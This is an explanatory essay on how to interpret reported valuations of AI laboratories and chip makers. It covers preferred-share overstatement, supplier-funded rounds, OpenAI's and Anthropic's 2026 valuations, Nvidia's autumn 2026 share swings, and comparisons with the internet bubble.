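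The fraction sold can be much smaller than in this example. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* reports that OpenAI had received about $11 billion by 6 November 2026. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, the investors bought less than 1% of the company.

### Preferred shares and ordinary shares

The multiplication works if all shares are alike. But start-ups usually sell investors preferred shares, which carry protections that the ordinary shares of founders and employees lack. Typically, the holders get their money back before anyone else if the company is sold for a low price, and they can exchange their preferred shares for ordinary ones if it does well.

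Suppose the laboratory in the example is equally likely to end up worth $15 billion or to fetch $500 million in a forced sale. In the good case, every share is worth $15. In the bad case, the new investors have first claim and take the whole $500 million, or $5 a share. Ignoring discounting, a preferred share is worth $10 on average, which is what the investors paid, but an ordinary share is worth only $7.50. The whole laboratory is worth $7.75 billion, so the post-money valuation of $10 billion overstates its value by 29%, even though nobody has misjudged the company's prospects.

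Gornall and Strebulaev (2020), in *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, estimated this error for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. They took the terms of each class of shares from legal filings and used option-pricing methods to value each class from the price of the newest one. Reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and 14 companies were valued at more than twice their fair value. A company whose valuation is 48% too high is worth about a third less than reported. Ordinary shares were overvalued by 56%, and 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion after the correction.

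One of their examples is the payments company Square, which sold preferred shares for $15.46 each in October 2014. Multiplying that price by all 388 million of its shares, preferred and ordinary, gave a valuation of $6 billion. However, the company had promised the buyers at least $15.46 a share if another company bought Square, and at least $18.56 if it listed on an exchange. In their 2017 working paper, Gornall and Strebulaev put Square's fair value at the time of the sale at $2.2 billion. A year after the sale, Square listed at $9 a share and had to give these investors about two ordinary shares for each preferred one. At $9, the original 388 million shares were worth about $3.5 billion, which was far less than $6 billion but well above the $2.2 billion estimate for the year before.

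A valuation can even rise while the company's value falls. SpaceX reported a 36% higher valuation in August 2008, during the financial crisis, after promising its new investors twice their money back. On the same model, its fair value had fallen by 67%.

The overstatements reported in the working paper ranged from 5% to 250%, depending on the terms, and press reports on OpenAI's latest round give the price without the terms. The companies in the sample were also far smaller than today's laboratories. Dividing OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation by 1.48 gives about $845 billion, but for these reasons that figure is not a reliable estimate of its true value.

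### The keenest buyers

A private company chooses whom to sell shares to, and it prefers the investors who will pay the most. Suppose ten funds have $1 billion each to invest. The first values the example laboratory's shares at $1 each, the second at $2, and so on up to $10. If the laboratory needs $1 billion, it can charge $10 a share. If it needs $5 billion, it has to lower the price to $6 to attract enough funds, and its pre-money valuation falls from $9 billion to $5.4 billion even though no fund has changed its opinion of the company.

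The first reports of OpenAI's autumn round fit this pattern. Ghaffary (2026) reports in *OpenAI weighs fresh funding at $1.2 trillion valuation ahead of IPO* that investors started the talks. OpenAI then tried to raise $30 billion or more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and ended up with a smaller sum at $1.25 trillion. AI shares were falling at the time, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction came from OpenAI running out of keen buyers.

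Pessimists have little influence on a private company's price. If they think a listed company is overvalued, they can sell it short, which means borrowing its shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less. The selling pushes the price down. Short selling is rarely possible with a private company, because hardly anyone lends its shares and the company often controls who may own them. Someone who thinks OpenAI is worth only $300 billion can decline to invest, but this leaves the valuation unchanged. Gornall and Strebulaev cite a survey in which 91% of venture capitalists said unicorns were overvalued. Valuations could stay high anyway because each round needed only a few investors who disagreed, or whose protections were good enough that they didn't care.

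### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the largest investors in AI laboratories also sell them chips or computing. Gulf News' *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* (2026) lists the main commitments to the OpenAI round that closed in March as $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Amazon and Nvidia, both suppliers, committed about two thirds of the $122 billion total. Amazon announced its investment together with a partnership to provide OpenAI with computing.

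A supplier can have good reason to pay more for a laboratory's shares than they are worth. Suppose Nvidia invests $10 billion in a laboratory, which spends it all on Nvidia chips that it could not otherwise have afforded. At its present net margin of 56%, Nvidia earns $5.6 billion on the sale. The shares have effectively cost it $4.4 billion, so it gains even if they are worth half of what it paid. If the laboratory would have bought the chips anyway, Nvidia gets no such discount.

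Anthropic's arrangements with its suppliers go back several years. *Google to supply AI chips to Anthropic in multibillion-dollar deal* (Alba, Ludlow and Metz, 2025) reports that Google had invested about $3 billion in the company by October 2025 and then agreed to supply it with up to a million chips. Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) describes a more explicit exchange, in which AMD, Nvidia's main rival, will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic as the laboratory puts AMD's servers into use. In an earlier deal, AMD gave OpenAI the option to buy about 10% of AMD.

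When Anthropic went public, seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of its shares in a private placement, a direct sale to selected investors. Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?* lists $10 billion each from Google and Nvidia, $2.5 billion from AMD, $1 billion each from Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft, and $500 million from TSMC. Most of them supply Anthropic or belong to its chip supply chain. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* names Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, AMD and Broadcom among the companies with large contracts under Anthropic's $901 billion of commitments.

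These purchases probably distorted Anthropic's price less than supplier money distorted OpenAI's in March. The seven companies provided about a quarter of the $107.3 billion that the listing and the placement first raised. According to the filing quoted in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*, they agreed to pay whatever the public offering price turned out to be, and Google was partly fulfilling an earlier commitment. The announcement may still have encouraged other buyers. Suppliers also know more than most investors about how much computing a laboratory is ordering, so their willingness to invest is some evidence of real demand, but it is hard to tell how much of that willingness comes from their wish to sell more chips.

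### OpenAI's valuations, completed and reported

Newspapers often report a valuation weeks before any investor has bought at that price, and sometimes no investor ever does. In the table, only the October 2025, March 2026 and November 2026 rows show prices at which investors have completed a purchase.

| Date | Valuation of OpenAI | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $500 billion | $6.6 billion | Completed sale by current and former employees |
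| December 2025 | about $750 billion | up to $100 billion | Reported talks |
| February 2026 | $730 billion pre-money | $110 billion | Announced commitments |
| March 2026 | $852 billion post-money | $122 billion | Completed round |
| Mid-September 2026 | more than $1.2 trillion | not reported | Reported early talks |
| Late September 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $30 billion or more | Reported target |
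| 23 October 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about $30 billion | Reported talks |
| Early November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | about $11 billion | Completed first part |

Rumored figures can be fairly accurate. The $750 billion in Reuters' *OpenAI discussed raising tens of billions at about $750 billion valuation* (2025) was close to the company's pre-money valuation two months later. The rumored $1.4 trillion valuation was 12% above the $1.25 trillion at which investors eventually bought in. On 12 November, Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, citing CNBC, reported that OpenAI had raised $15 billion, half of what it originally sought.

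The February and March figures belong to the same round. Adding $122 billion to $730 billion gives $852 billion, so the apparent growth between the two months is only the investors' money. OpenAI's valuation rose by 70% between October 2025 and March 2026, but its share price rose by less, because part of that increase was also new investment. Comparing the old post-money valuation of $500 billion with the new pre-money valuation of $730 billion gives a share price increase of about 46%, as long as OpenAI issued few other shares in between. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* (2026) makes the same comparison for the autumn round and finds an increase of 47%, treating $1.25 trillion as a pre-money figure.

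Long gaps between rounds are another problem. From March to early November, OpenAI's last completed valuation was $852 billion, although its revenue grew by about 50% between the second and third quarters alone. A price can even be out of date on the day a round closes. Bloomberg's *OpenAI shifts value to US$1.25 trillion as funding talks finalise* shows that the parties were discussing $1.25 trillion on 23 October. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 6.4%. By the next day OpenAI had received the first $11 billion of the round, still at the October price.

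### Anthropic's shares before and after listing

Anthropic's last private round, in May 2026, raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The Paypers recounts that prospective buyers revised their estimates of the company's value several times before the listing. In early October they thought it might be worth up to $2 trillion. After the company briefed them on its finances later that month, they lowered this to between $1.4 and $1.5 trillion. After 5 November they were discussing $1.2 to $1.3 trillion, and some were discussing $1.1 trillion.

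Anthropic first proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share and then sold the shares at $83. According to The National, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. A company and its banks set the offer price, and they can set it below what the most eager buyers would pay. Trading opened at $111.50. If the 980 million shares in the offering had sold at that price, they would have raised another $28 billion.

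At the first day's closing price of $97.17, the press valued the company at both $1.27 trillion, based on the roughly 13.1 billion shares outstanding, and about $1.75 trillion, based on a fully diluted count of about 18 billion. The fully diluted count adds employees' options and restricted shares, along with shares reserved for matching charitable donations. It is better for comparison with private valuations, but it slightly overstates what the present owners hold, because employees have to pay to exercise options and some will leave before they receive all their shares.

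Even fully diluted share counts can differ. Asianet Newsable's *Google, Nvidia, AMD And Others To Invest $26B In Anthropic Alongside IPO* used 16.9 billion shares and valued Anthropic at up to $1.3 trillion at $78 a share, while other reports said $1.4 trillion. The counts differ by about 1.1 billion shares, close to the number Anthropic was about to issue, so the lower figure was probably a pre-money valuation.

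The table applies both counts to the later prices. The number of shares outstanding rises to about 13.3 billion after the first day, mostly because the banks used an option to buy more.

| Date | Price | Value, shares outstanding | Value, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.08 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $1.46 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
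| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.27 trillion | $1.75 trillion |
| 25 November, lowest trade | $73.85 | $0.98 trillion | $1.33 trillion |
| 1 December, close | $110.76 | $1.47 trillion | $2.0 trillion |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | $1.61 trillion | $2.2 trillion |

The shares first closed below the offer price on 24 November, as finanzen.at's *Is Anthropic Stock a Buy Before Its Dec. 15 Share Unlock?* (2026) notes. They were back above $110 a week later and traded at $112.71 on the morning of 2 December.

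Reported valuations can easily mislead readers about these movements because articles count shares differently. On 24 November, The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* gave a valuation of $1.5 trillion at $82.78 a share. On 3 December, CNA gave $1.63 trillion at $122.18. The share price had risen by 48%, but the valuation appears to have risen by only 9% because the first article used the fully diluted share count and the second used the shares outstanding. Mint's *Anthropic shares crash below IPO price of $83 after record Nasdaq debut* switches between the two counts within a sentence, so the company's value appears to fall from almost $2 trillion to about $1 trillion, although the share price had fallen by 31%.

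Even at its lowest price, Anthropic was worth 38% more than in May on a fully diluted basis, or about a quarter more after subtracting the new money raised in the listing. This doesn't prove that private investors' $965 billion valuation in May was fair, because Anthropic's business has grown so much since then. Its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion was more than its revenue for the whole first half of the year.

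The estimates made shortly before the listing are a closer comparison. Assuming they included promised shares, those made after 5 November were all too low, since the public never paid as little as $1.3 trillion. Prices in the first two weeks of trading matched the October estimates, but they also matched almost any figure between $1.33 trillion and $2.2 trillion. This is some evidence against the idea that private investors always overpay. But it comes from only one company, and these investors were estimating the price of ordinary shares, so the problem of preferred shares didn't arise.

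Listing removes some of the problems with private valuations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, states that its Class A and Class N shares have identical rights except for voting and conversion. It is therefore reasonable to multiply one share price by the total number of shares in both classes. Listed shares also get a new price every trading day, and shareholders who think the price is too high can sell.

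But lock-up agreements barred most existing shareholders from selling at first. Up to 303 million more shares can be sold from 15 December. Funds that track share indexes will have to buy Anthropic shares once the company joins those indexes, regardless of the price. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* cites an estimate that such funds will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

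### Setting Anthropic's price beside its revenue

At the first close, Anthropic's fully diluted value was about 26 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, which was twelve times as high as a year earlier. But the same share price can give very different ratios. On 24 November, when the share price was $82.78, The Straits Times put the valuation at about 40 times sales over the previous twelve months. The fully diluted value was 22 times annualized third-quarter revenue, and the value of the outstanding shares alone was 16 times that revenue.

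OpenAI's valuation in early November was higher relative to its revenue than Anthropic's. Interfax-Ukraine reports third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion for OpenAI, which better fits the lower of the two reports of its annualized revenue. At that quarter's rate, the $1.25 trillion valuation was 31 times annualized revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic at its offer price. The private price may have been too high, but investors may also have expected OpenAI's revenue to grow faster after the release of its latest model.

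Some of Anthropic's revenue may not last. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, probably including rival laboratories that train their models on Claude's answers. According to Mint, Anthropic also recorded a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion in 2026 because its convertible notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares) and similar instruments had become more valuable. The charge grew as investors valued Anthropic more highly, so it is not evidence that the business was doing badly.

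### Checklist for a reported valuation

- **Date:** When did the buyers agree on the price? It may have been weeks before the round closed.
- **Share count:** Does the figure include promised shares, and does it include the new money? For Anthropic, the promised shares add more than a third.
- **Type of share:** Did the buyers get preferred shares, and what were they promised if the company did badly? If the terms are secret, the valuation is probably too high by an unknown amount.
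- **Buyers:** How much of the money came from companies that sell chips or computing to the laboratory, and how much of the company did the investors buy?
- **Completed or rumored:** Has anyone paid this price? If the report describes talks, the last completed round is the safer figure, with its date attached.

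## Finding out why a valuation moved

Even a correctly reported valuation can change for reasons that have little to do with AI. Investors may have changed their forecasts of a firm's profits, or the yearly return they require. They may have become more or less uncertain about its growth, which can move the price even when the average forecast stays the same. Or they may have corrected a mispricing, meaning they had been paying too much or too little. Nvidia's shares lost almost half their value in the autumn of 2026 and then gained nearly $1 trillion in a day. Each of these explanations probably accounts for part of those changes.

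### How small a change can halve a price

Under the present-value formula, a firm with steadily growing payouts is worth next year's payout divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. Nvidia's price fell by 47.5%, to 52.5% of its earlier level. If next year's payout stays the same, the gap has to widen by a factor of 1/0.525, or about 1.9. Suppose the discount rate starts at 10% and expected growth at 7%, a gap of 3 percentage points. The gap would have to widen to 5.7 points, which happens if investors lower their growth forecast to 4.3% a year, or if they still expect 7% but require a return of 12.7%.

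Fast-growing firms are the most exposed because their gap is small. Adding the same 2.7 percentage points to a slow-growing firm's gap of 8% would lower its price by only a quarter.

The higher required return also has to last. If investors required 12.7% for just two years and then went back to 10%, the price would fall by about 5%, so a rise in interest rates that everyone expects to be brief can't explain a halving.

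### What Campbell and Shiller found

In *The Dividend-Price Ratio and Expectations of Future Dividends and Discount Factors* (1988), John Campbell and Robert Shiller developed a way to separate profit forecasts from discount rates using past data. A shareholder's return consists of dividends and the change in price, so if a share is expensive relative to its dividend, the dividend must later grow quickly, shareholders must earn low returns, or the share must stay expensive for ever. Leaving out the last case, we can check which of the other two usually followed high prices in the past. If it was fast dividend growth, investors were mostly forecasting dividends, and if it was poor returns, they had in effect accepted a lower discount rate.

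In American data going back to 1871, dividend growth explained only part of the swings in valuations. Campbell's *A Variance Decomposition for Stock Returns* (1991) estimated that news about future dividends accounted for a third to a half of the unexpected movement of the stock market between 1927 and 1988, and changes in expected returns for the rest.

In *What Drives Firm-Level Stock Returns?* (2002), Tuomo Vuolteenaho found that for a typical share, news about profits varied more than twice as much as news about discount rates. Across the market, though, one firm's good news and another's bad news largely cancel out, while a change in the discount rate moves most shares in the same direction. A change in profit forecasts is therefore the better first guess when one share falls alone, and a change in discount rates is the better guess when the whole market falls. This is harder to apply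 to Nvidia, which is big enough to move the market by itself.

Campbell and Shiller also tried to measure discount rates directly, from interest rates, consumption and the volatility of share prices, but these measures explained little. What people call the discount rate is therefore mostly the part of a price movement left unexplained. This weakens the method, because poor returns after a high price might mean that investors knowingly accepted them or, equally, that they expected too much and were disappointed.

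Ricardo De la O and Sean Myers (2021), in *Subjective Cash Flow and Discount Rate Expectations*, used surveys to try to separate the effects of expected dividends and expected returns on share prices. Expected dividend growth explained at least 93% of the movement in the ratio of price to dividends for the S&P 500 index of large American companies, while the returns people said they expected barely moved. But the ratio did not predict the dividend growth that followed. If that is right, share prices are forecasts of profits, though often bad ones, which is only partly reassuring for someone who reads a valuation as a forecast about AI.

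### Why uncertainty can raise a price

Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year from a firm and know that its payouts will grow at 5% a year forever. The firm is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05), or 20 times next year's payout. Now suppose they think growth will be either 2% or 8%, with equal chance. Average growth is still 5%, but the firm is worth 12.5 times next year's payout at 2% growth and 50 times at 8%, so its average value is about 31 times. Uncertainty has raised the price by more than half because growth compounds, so fast growth adds more value than slow growth takes away.

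Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi (2006) applied this argument to technology shares in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?*, and answered "not necessarily". They used a valuation model to calculate how much uncertainty about long-run profitability would justify prices on the Nasdaq exchange at their peak. The amount was high but, in their view, plausible for that time. They cited the sharp daily swings of Nasdaq shares as support, since investors who know little about a firm's long-run growth should revise their estimates a lot whenever news arrives.

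The argument holds only if the discount rate stays the same. In the example, if uncertainty also led investors to require 11.4% instead of 10%, the price would drop back to 20 times the payout, erasing the whole effect. *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) addresses this problem with an account in which a boom and a crash can happen without anyone making a mistake. In it, while a new technology is small, its failure would hurt only a few firms, and investors can protect themselves by owning many others. Once the whole economy depends on the technology, owning many firms no longer protects them, so they require a higher return and prices fall, even though the technology has succeeded.

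Other economists think investors made many pricing mistakes. Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson (2003), in *DotCom Mania*, argued that optimists set the prices of internet shares because pessimists found it hard to sell them short, and that prices collapsed as lock-up agreements expired and insiders could sell. Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, described a case from March 2000, when the equipment maker 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm to the public and planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, about one and a half Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $143. It closed at $81.81, which meant investors were valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business, at about minus $60 a share. Uncertainty about Palm's future cannot explain this gap, because both prices depended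 on the same future.

Only a few companies were mispriced this plainly, and Pástor and Veronesi were writing about the Nasdaq as a whole. But Lamont and Thaler's point is hard to dismiss. Investors who failed to correct an error they could spot with simple multiplication could easily have missed errors that depended on a forecast for 2010.

### Nvidia from October to December 2026

Nvidia closed at a record $239.24 on 6 October, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Stock Plunge Wipes Out Nearly $500 Billion in One Day* (2026). The shares then slid for a month. Mark Fuchs of Fuchs Capital Partners, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Stock Markets Plunge as Dow Sheds 1,833 Points*, blamed high valuations, weak free cash flow and the cost of borrowing. The US Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, and traders expected another rise in December.

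On 3 November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Voters also decided 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction, and Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*, reports that most passed. The stock market as a whole rose the next day, but Nvidia fell 3% and Vertiv, which makes equipment for data centres, fell 13%.

In the rout on 5 November, Nvidia fell 9.3% and its rival AMD fell 17%. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the data-centre capacity the US was expected to add in 2028, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

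A week later Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026) explains that the board had opened an inquiry into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. The shares fell by more than 14% in early trading on 12 November and then recovered part of the loss.

Nvidia's results of 17 November were better than investors had hoped. Revenue was $115.8 billion, while analysts had expected about $108.9 billion, and Fakti.bg's *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion* notes that the shares rose about 4% in after-hours trading. But RTTNews' *NVIDIA Q3 Profit More Than Doubles* (2026) reports that the company expected its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%, which would mean about $4 billion less profit in a quarter with $130 billion of sales.

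Three days later the shares dropped 14%, after Reuters reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. On Monday 23 November the board reinstated Huang, though it had said it did not intend to, and the shares rose 31%. They lost part of that gain over the next two days. IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens* mentions new US tariff proposals, an inflation figure slightly above forecasts and a trade blacklisting of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer.

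| Period | Nvidia's share price at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October (record close) | $239.24 | |
| To 4 November | about $200 | −16% |
| 5 November | $181.60 | −9% |
| 6 to 11 November | about $174 | −4% |
| 12 to 19 November | about $146 | −16% |
| 20 November | about $125.50 | −14% |
| 23 November | $165.05 | +31% |
| 24 November | $155.38 | −6% |
| To 2 December | $151.72 | −2% |

By 2 December the shares had recovered 21% from their lowest close and were still 37% below the record.

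### Sorting the reported causes

Reporters have to explain a fall in a company's share price within hours, and nobody can observe why millions of people sold. Their explanations are easier to judge after comparing how different companies' shares moved on the same day. If Nvidia's rivals fall along with it, something has happened to the industry, but if they rise, something has probably happened to Nvidia.

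NDTV Profit's *Nvidia After Huang* reports that AMD and Broadcom shares rose on 12 November as investors considered what the two companies might gain from a weakened Nvidia. Investors seem to have expected other firms to take some of Nvidia's sales, which is little evidence of how many chips the world will buy.

On 4 and 5 November, by contrast, nearly every data centre supplier lost value, and AMD lost more than Nvidia. The companies that pay for the data centres did much better. Some of the largest rose on 4 November, and Amazon and Alphabet fell by only 2.2% the next day. We would expect this if investors thought less would be built, because a cancelled data centre loses the supplier a sale but saves the buyer money. It would be harder to explain if investors had concluded that AI was less useful, since Amazon and Alphabet hope to earn a great deal from it.

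| Reported cause | What changed | Bearing on AI's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on data-centre construction | Expected profits, and the chance of very fast growth | Some, since less computing power could slow AI down |
| Doubts that spending on AI will pay | Expected profits | Direct |
| Huang's resignation and return | Expected profits of Nvidia | Very little |
| Accounting investigation | Expected profits of Nvidia, and trust in its figures | Little, unless demand for chips was weaker than reported |
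| Export controls and tariffs | Expected profits | Little |
| Higher interest rates, tighter credit | Discount rate | None directly, but they make data centres costlier |
| Investors selling because others are selling | Mispricing | None |

Only the first two rows have much to do with AI's prospects, and neither involves a discovery about what AI systems can do. No outlet reported that investors were selling because models had stopped improving.

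Pástor and Veronesi's argument helps explain why limits on construction could matter so much. If new laws capped growth at 7% for the firm whose growth will be either 2% or 8%, its expected growth would fall only from 5% to 4.5%. But its price would fall by 27%, because the good case would be worth 33 times next year's payout instead of 50. Much of a fast-growing firm's value comes from the best outcomes, so a rule that affects only those outcomes can still be very costly for shareholders.

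Comparing Nvidia with the wider market gives a rough estimate of how much interest rates could explain. Bomey shows that the S&P 500 lost 11.6% while Nvidia lost 47.5%. Suppose, generously, that a higher discount rate caused the index's entire fall. If the average company's gap between discount rate and growth is 4%, the discount rate must have risen by about half a percentage point. Adding half a point to a gap of 3% for Nvidia lowers its price by about 15%. That leaves most of Nvidia's fall unexplained, although investors may have raised the return they require by more for AI companies than for others. Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore ISI similarly said that "AI stress is not mostly due to the Fed", but that it was no coincidence that it came while the Fed was raising rates.

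*Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* (Hong, 2026) treats the rise of 23 November as the value of one man, but the other movements don't fit this reading. If Huang was worth nearly $1 trillion when he came back, Nvidia should have lost about as much when he left. NDTV Profit puts the fall on 12 November at 8.2%, or around $340 billion. Investors had partly expected the resignation, but even the total loss since the board began its inquiry was only a little more than $550 billion.

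Something else must have changed on the 23rd. Hong reports that President Trump claimed to have persuaded the board and said a government investigation had cleared Huang. Investors may have concluded that Nvidia faced less risk from the authorities, even though the SEC and the company's own board were still investigating. They may also have thought Friday's price was too low. Other chip companies rose too. IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA Shares Skyrocket 31% After Trump Takes Credit* reports gains of 14% for TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, and nearly 15% for the chip designer Arm. It also reports that the Nasdaq 100 gained more than $2 trillion that day, so over half of the gain went to companies Huang doesn't run.

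Mispricing is the hardest cause to confirm. Bill Northey of US Bank Wealth Management said on 20 November that "sentiment is clearly winning the day", according to The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. A share that falls 14% on a Friday and rises 31% on the Monday must have been badly priced on at least one of those days, unless the weekend's news justified a $1 trillion increase in the firm's value. It is therefore risky to rely on a single day's price as a forecast. An average over October and November would have been a better summary of what investors believed than either the record high or the low.

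### The DeepSeek fall of January 2025

On 5 November, Nvidia's shares had their worst day since January 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Has Lost Nearly $1.4 Trillion Since Its October Record*. On 27 January 2025, the shares fell 17% and the company lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, had released R1, a model that came close to the best American models on many tests. It had also reported that the final training run of an earlier model, on which it built R1, cost less than $6 million. Investors concluded that laboratories might need far fewer chips.

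This was good news about AI, because capable models had turned out to be cheaper than most people thought, which if anything suggested faster progress and wider use. It was bad news only for companies that sell the expensive hardware. Shares in some likely buyers and users of AI, such as Meta and Salesforce, rose the same day. Someone who read Nvidia's share price as a measure of confidence in AI would have been wrong even about whether the news was good or bad.

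Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued at the time that cheaper AI would increase the total demand for computing, as more efficient steam engines had once increased the demand for coal. The evidence so far supports him. Nvidia's revenue rose by about 65% in the fiscal year that began that week, and its shares reached a record high within five months. Selling may still have been reasonable if investors saw a moderate chance of a large fall in demand, even though that fall didn't happen.

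### The internet boom

The late 1990s are the best-known case in which investors were right about a technology and still lost most of their money. About half of American adults used the internet in 2000, and more than nine in ten do now. But the Nasdaq Composite peaked in March 2000, fell 78% over the next two and a half years, and didn't close above its old record until 2015.

Cisco is the closest parallel to Nvidia, since it sold the equipment the internet ran on and was briefly the most valuable company in the world. Its yearly revenue tripled from $19 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2025, but its shares fell more than 80% from their March 2000 peak and did not regain it until December 2025. At that peak, investors were paying well over 100 times Cisco's yearly profit, and a tripling of sales over 25 years was far too little growth to justify that price.

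All four kinds of change played a part. Forecasts of profits fell because telephone companies had laid far more cable than anyone needed. They had relied on a widely repeated claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Competition also passed much of the internet's benefit to users. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from 4.75% to 5.75% in the nine months before the peak, and to 6.5% by May 2000. Investors also found out which firms would grow slowly. In the earlier example, finding out that growth will be 2% lowers the price by 60%. Finally, some shares had been mispriced. Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau found in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001) that shares in companies that added ".com" to their names gained 74% more than comparable shares in the ten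 days around the announcement, whether or not the companies did much business online.

The collapse of internet shares was therefore weak evidence about whether the internet would matter. A further collapse of AI shares would likewise be weak evidence that AI won't transform the economy, and people who expect such a transformation have no particular reason to expect today's shareholders to profit from it.

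### Whether AI shares are a bubble

People use the word "bubble" in at least two senses. In the stricter sense, buyers pay more than they think the future profits are worth because they hope to sell to someone else at an even higher price. In the looser sense, which most of the present argument is about, a price is much too high and likely to collapse.

Official institutions have mostly warned that valuations could fall, without claiming to know that they will. In December 2025 the Bank of England judged that American share valuations were close to their most stretched since the internet boom. In January 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that even a moderate correction in AI shares, together with tighter credit, would cut global growth by about 0.4 percentage points.

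Those who reject the comparison with 2000 point to profits. Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said in October 2025 that the leading AI companies actually have earnings. This argument has since become stronger. At its record price in October 2026, Nvidia was worth about 24 times its annualized profit, far below Cisco's ratio in 2000, and by 20 November the ratio had fallen below 12. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) notes that data-centre sales had also grown at other suppliers, more than doubling at AMD and rising by 78% at Intel.

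The usual reply is that the boom itself produced these profits. Critics of circular financing say that part of Nvidia's revenue depends on its own investments in its customers. Huang answers that the company is financing genuine demand. Both could be right, since a customer may want the chips but be unable to pay for them without the supplier's money. The test is whether end users eventually pay enough, and one quarter's results from a chip designer can't settle that.

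Debt is the other main point of dispute. In October 2025 Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, the IMF's chief economist, thought AI shares might crash as internet shares had, but that this was unlikely to cause a financial crisis because companies were paying for the boom mostly with their own cash. Companies now rely less on their own cash. In December the Bank of England reported that outside money, mostly debt, was expected to cover about half of spending on AI infrastructure over the next five years.

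The price of insurance against default shows how worried lenders have become. On 5 November 2026 the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia's chips, reached a record 12.7% of the insured amount per year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, a common assumption, that price implies a roughly 65% chance that CoreWeave defaults within five years. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers also charge for taking the risk. Still, the figure is very high for a company at the centre of a boom. Lenders also have less reason than shareholders to be overly optimistic, because they gain nothing extra if AI succeeds spectacularly.

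Several economists and strategists expected the autumn's losses to stop short of a collapse. Shane Oliver, an economist at the Australian fund manager AMP, said after 5 November that the decline could remain an ordinary correction if the wider economy held up. Gioino reports a more surprising argument, that opposition to data centres might partly deflate a bubble without bursting it. If local governments prevent companies from building too much, the companies will borrow less and have fewer empty buildings later. This seems plausible for Amazon or Alphabet, but it would do little for CoreWeave, which has already borrowed and needs to grow to repay its debts.

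Past booms give a rough idea of how likely a crash is after a sharp rise in share prices. In *Bubbles for Fama* (2019), Robin Greenwood, Andrei Shleifer and Yang You tested the economist Eugene Fama's claim that nobody can reliably identify a bubble in advance. They found 40 cases since the 1920s in which the shares of an American industry had at least doubled within two years and far outpaced the market. In 21 of them, the shares then crashed, falling by 40% or more within the next two years. Many of the others kept rising, so average returns after such a boom were not unusually low. Fama was therefore right about average returns, but the risk of a crash was much higher than in normal times.

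Chip shares have since met something close to both conditions. The Philadelphia semiconductor index was up 106.6% for the year by mid-June 2026. By 20 November it was up only 18.7%, a fall of 43% from its high. By this measure, chip shares had crashed, while most commentators had not yet agreed on whether there was a bubble. That same week, Nvidia reported the largest quarterly profit in its history.

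## Inferring expected takeoff speed from share prices

Investors are paying trillions of dollars for AI firms, which suggests that they expect AI to have large effects, but not necessarily soon. As Todd's critics pointed out, the same price fits profits that arrive early or late. Large effects could also come from either a gradual takeoff or an abrupt one, so a price is evidence about takeoff speed only if investors would have paid a different price had they expected the other kind.

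### A price as a sum over scenarios

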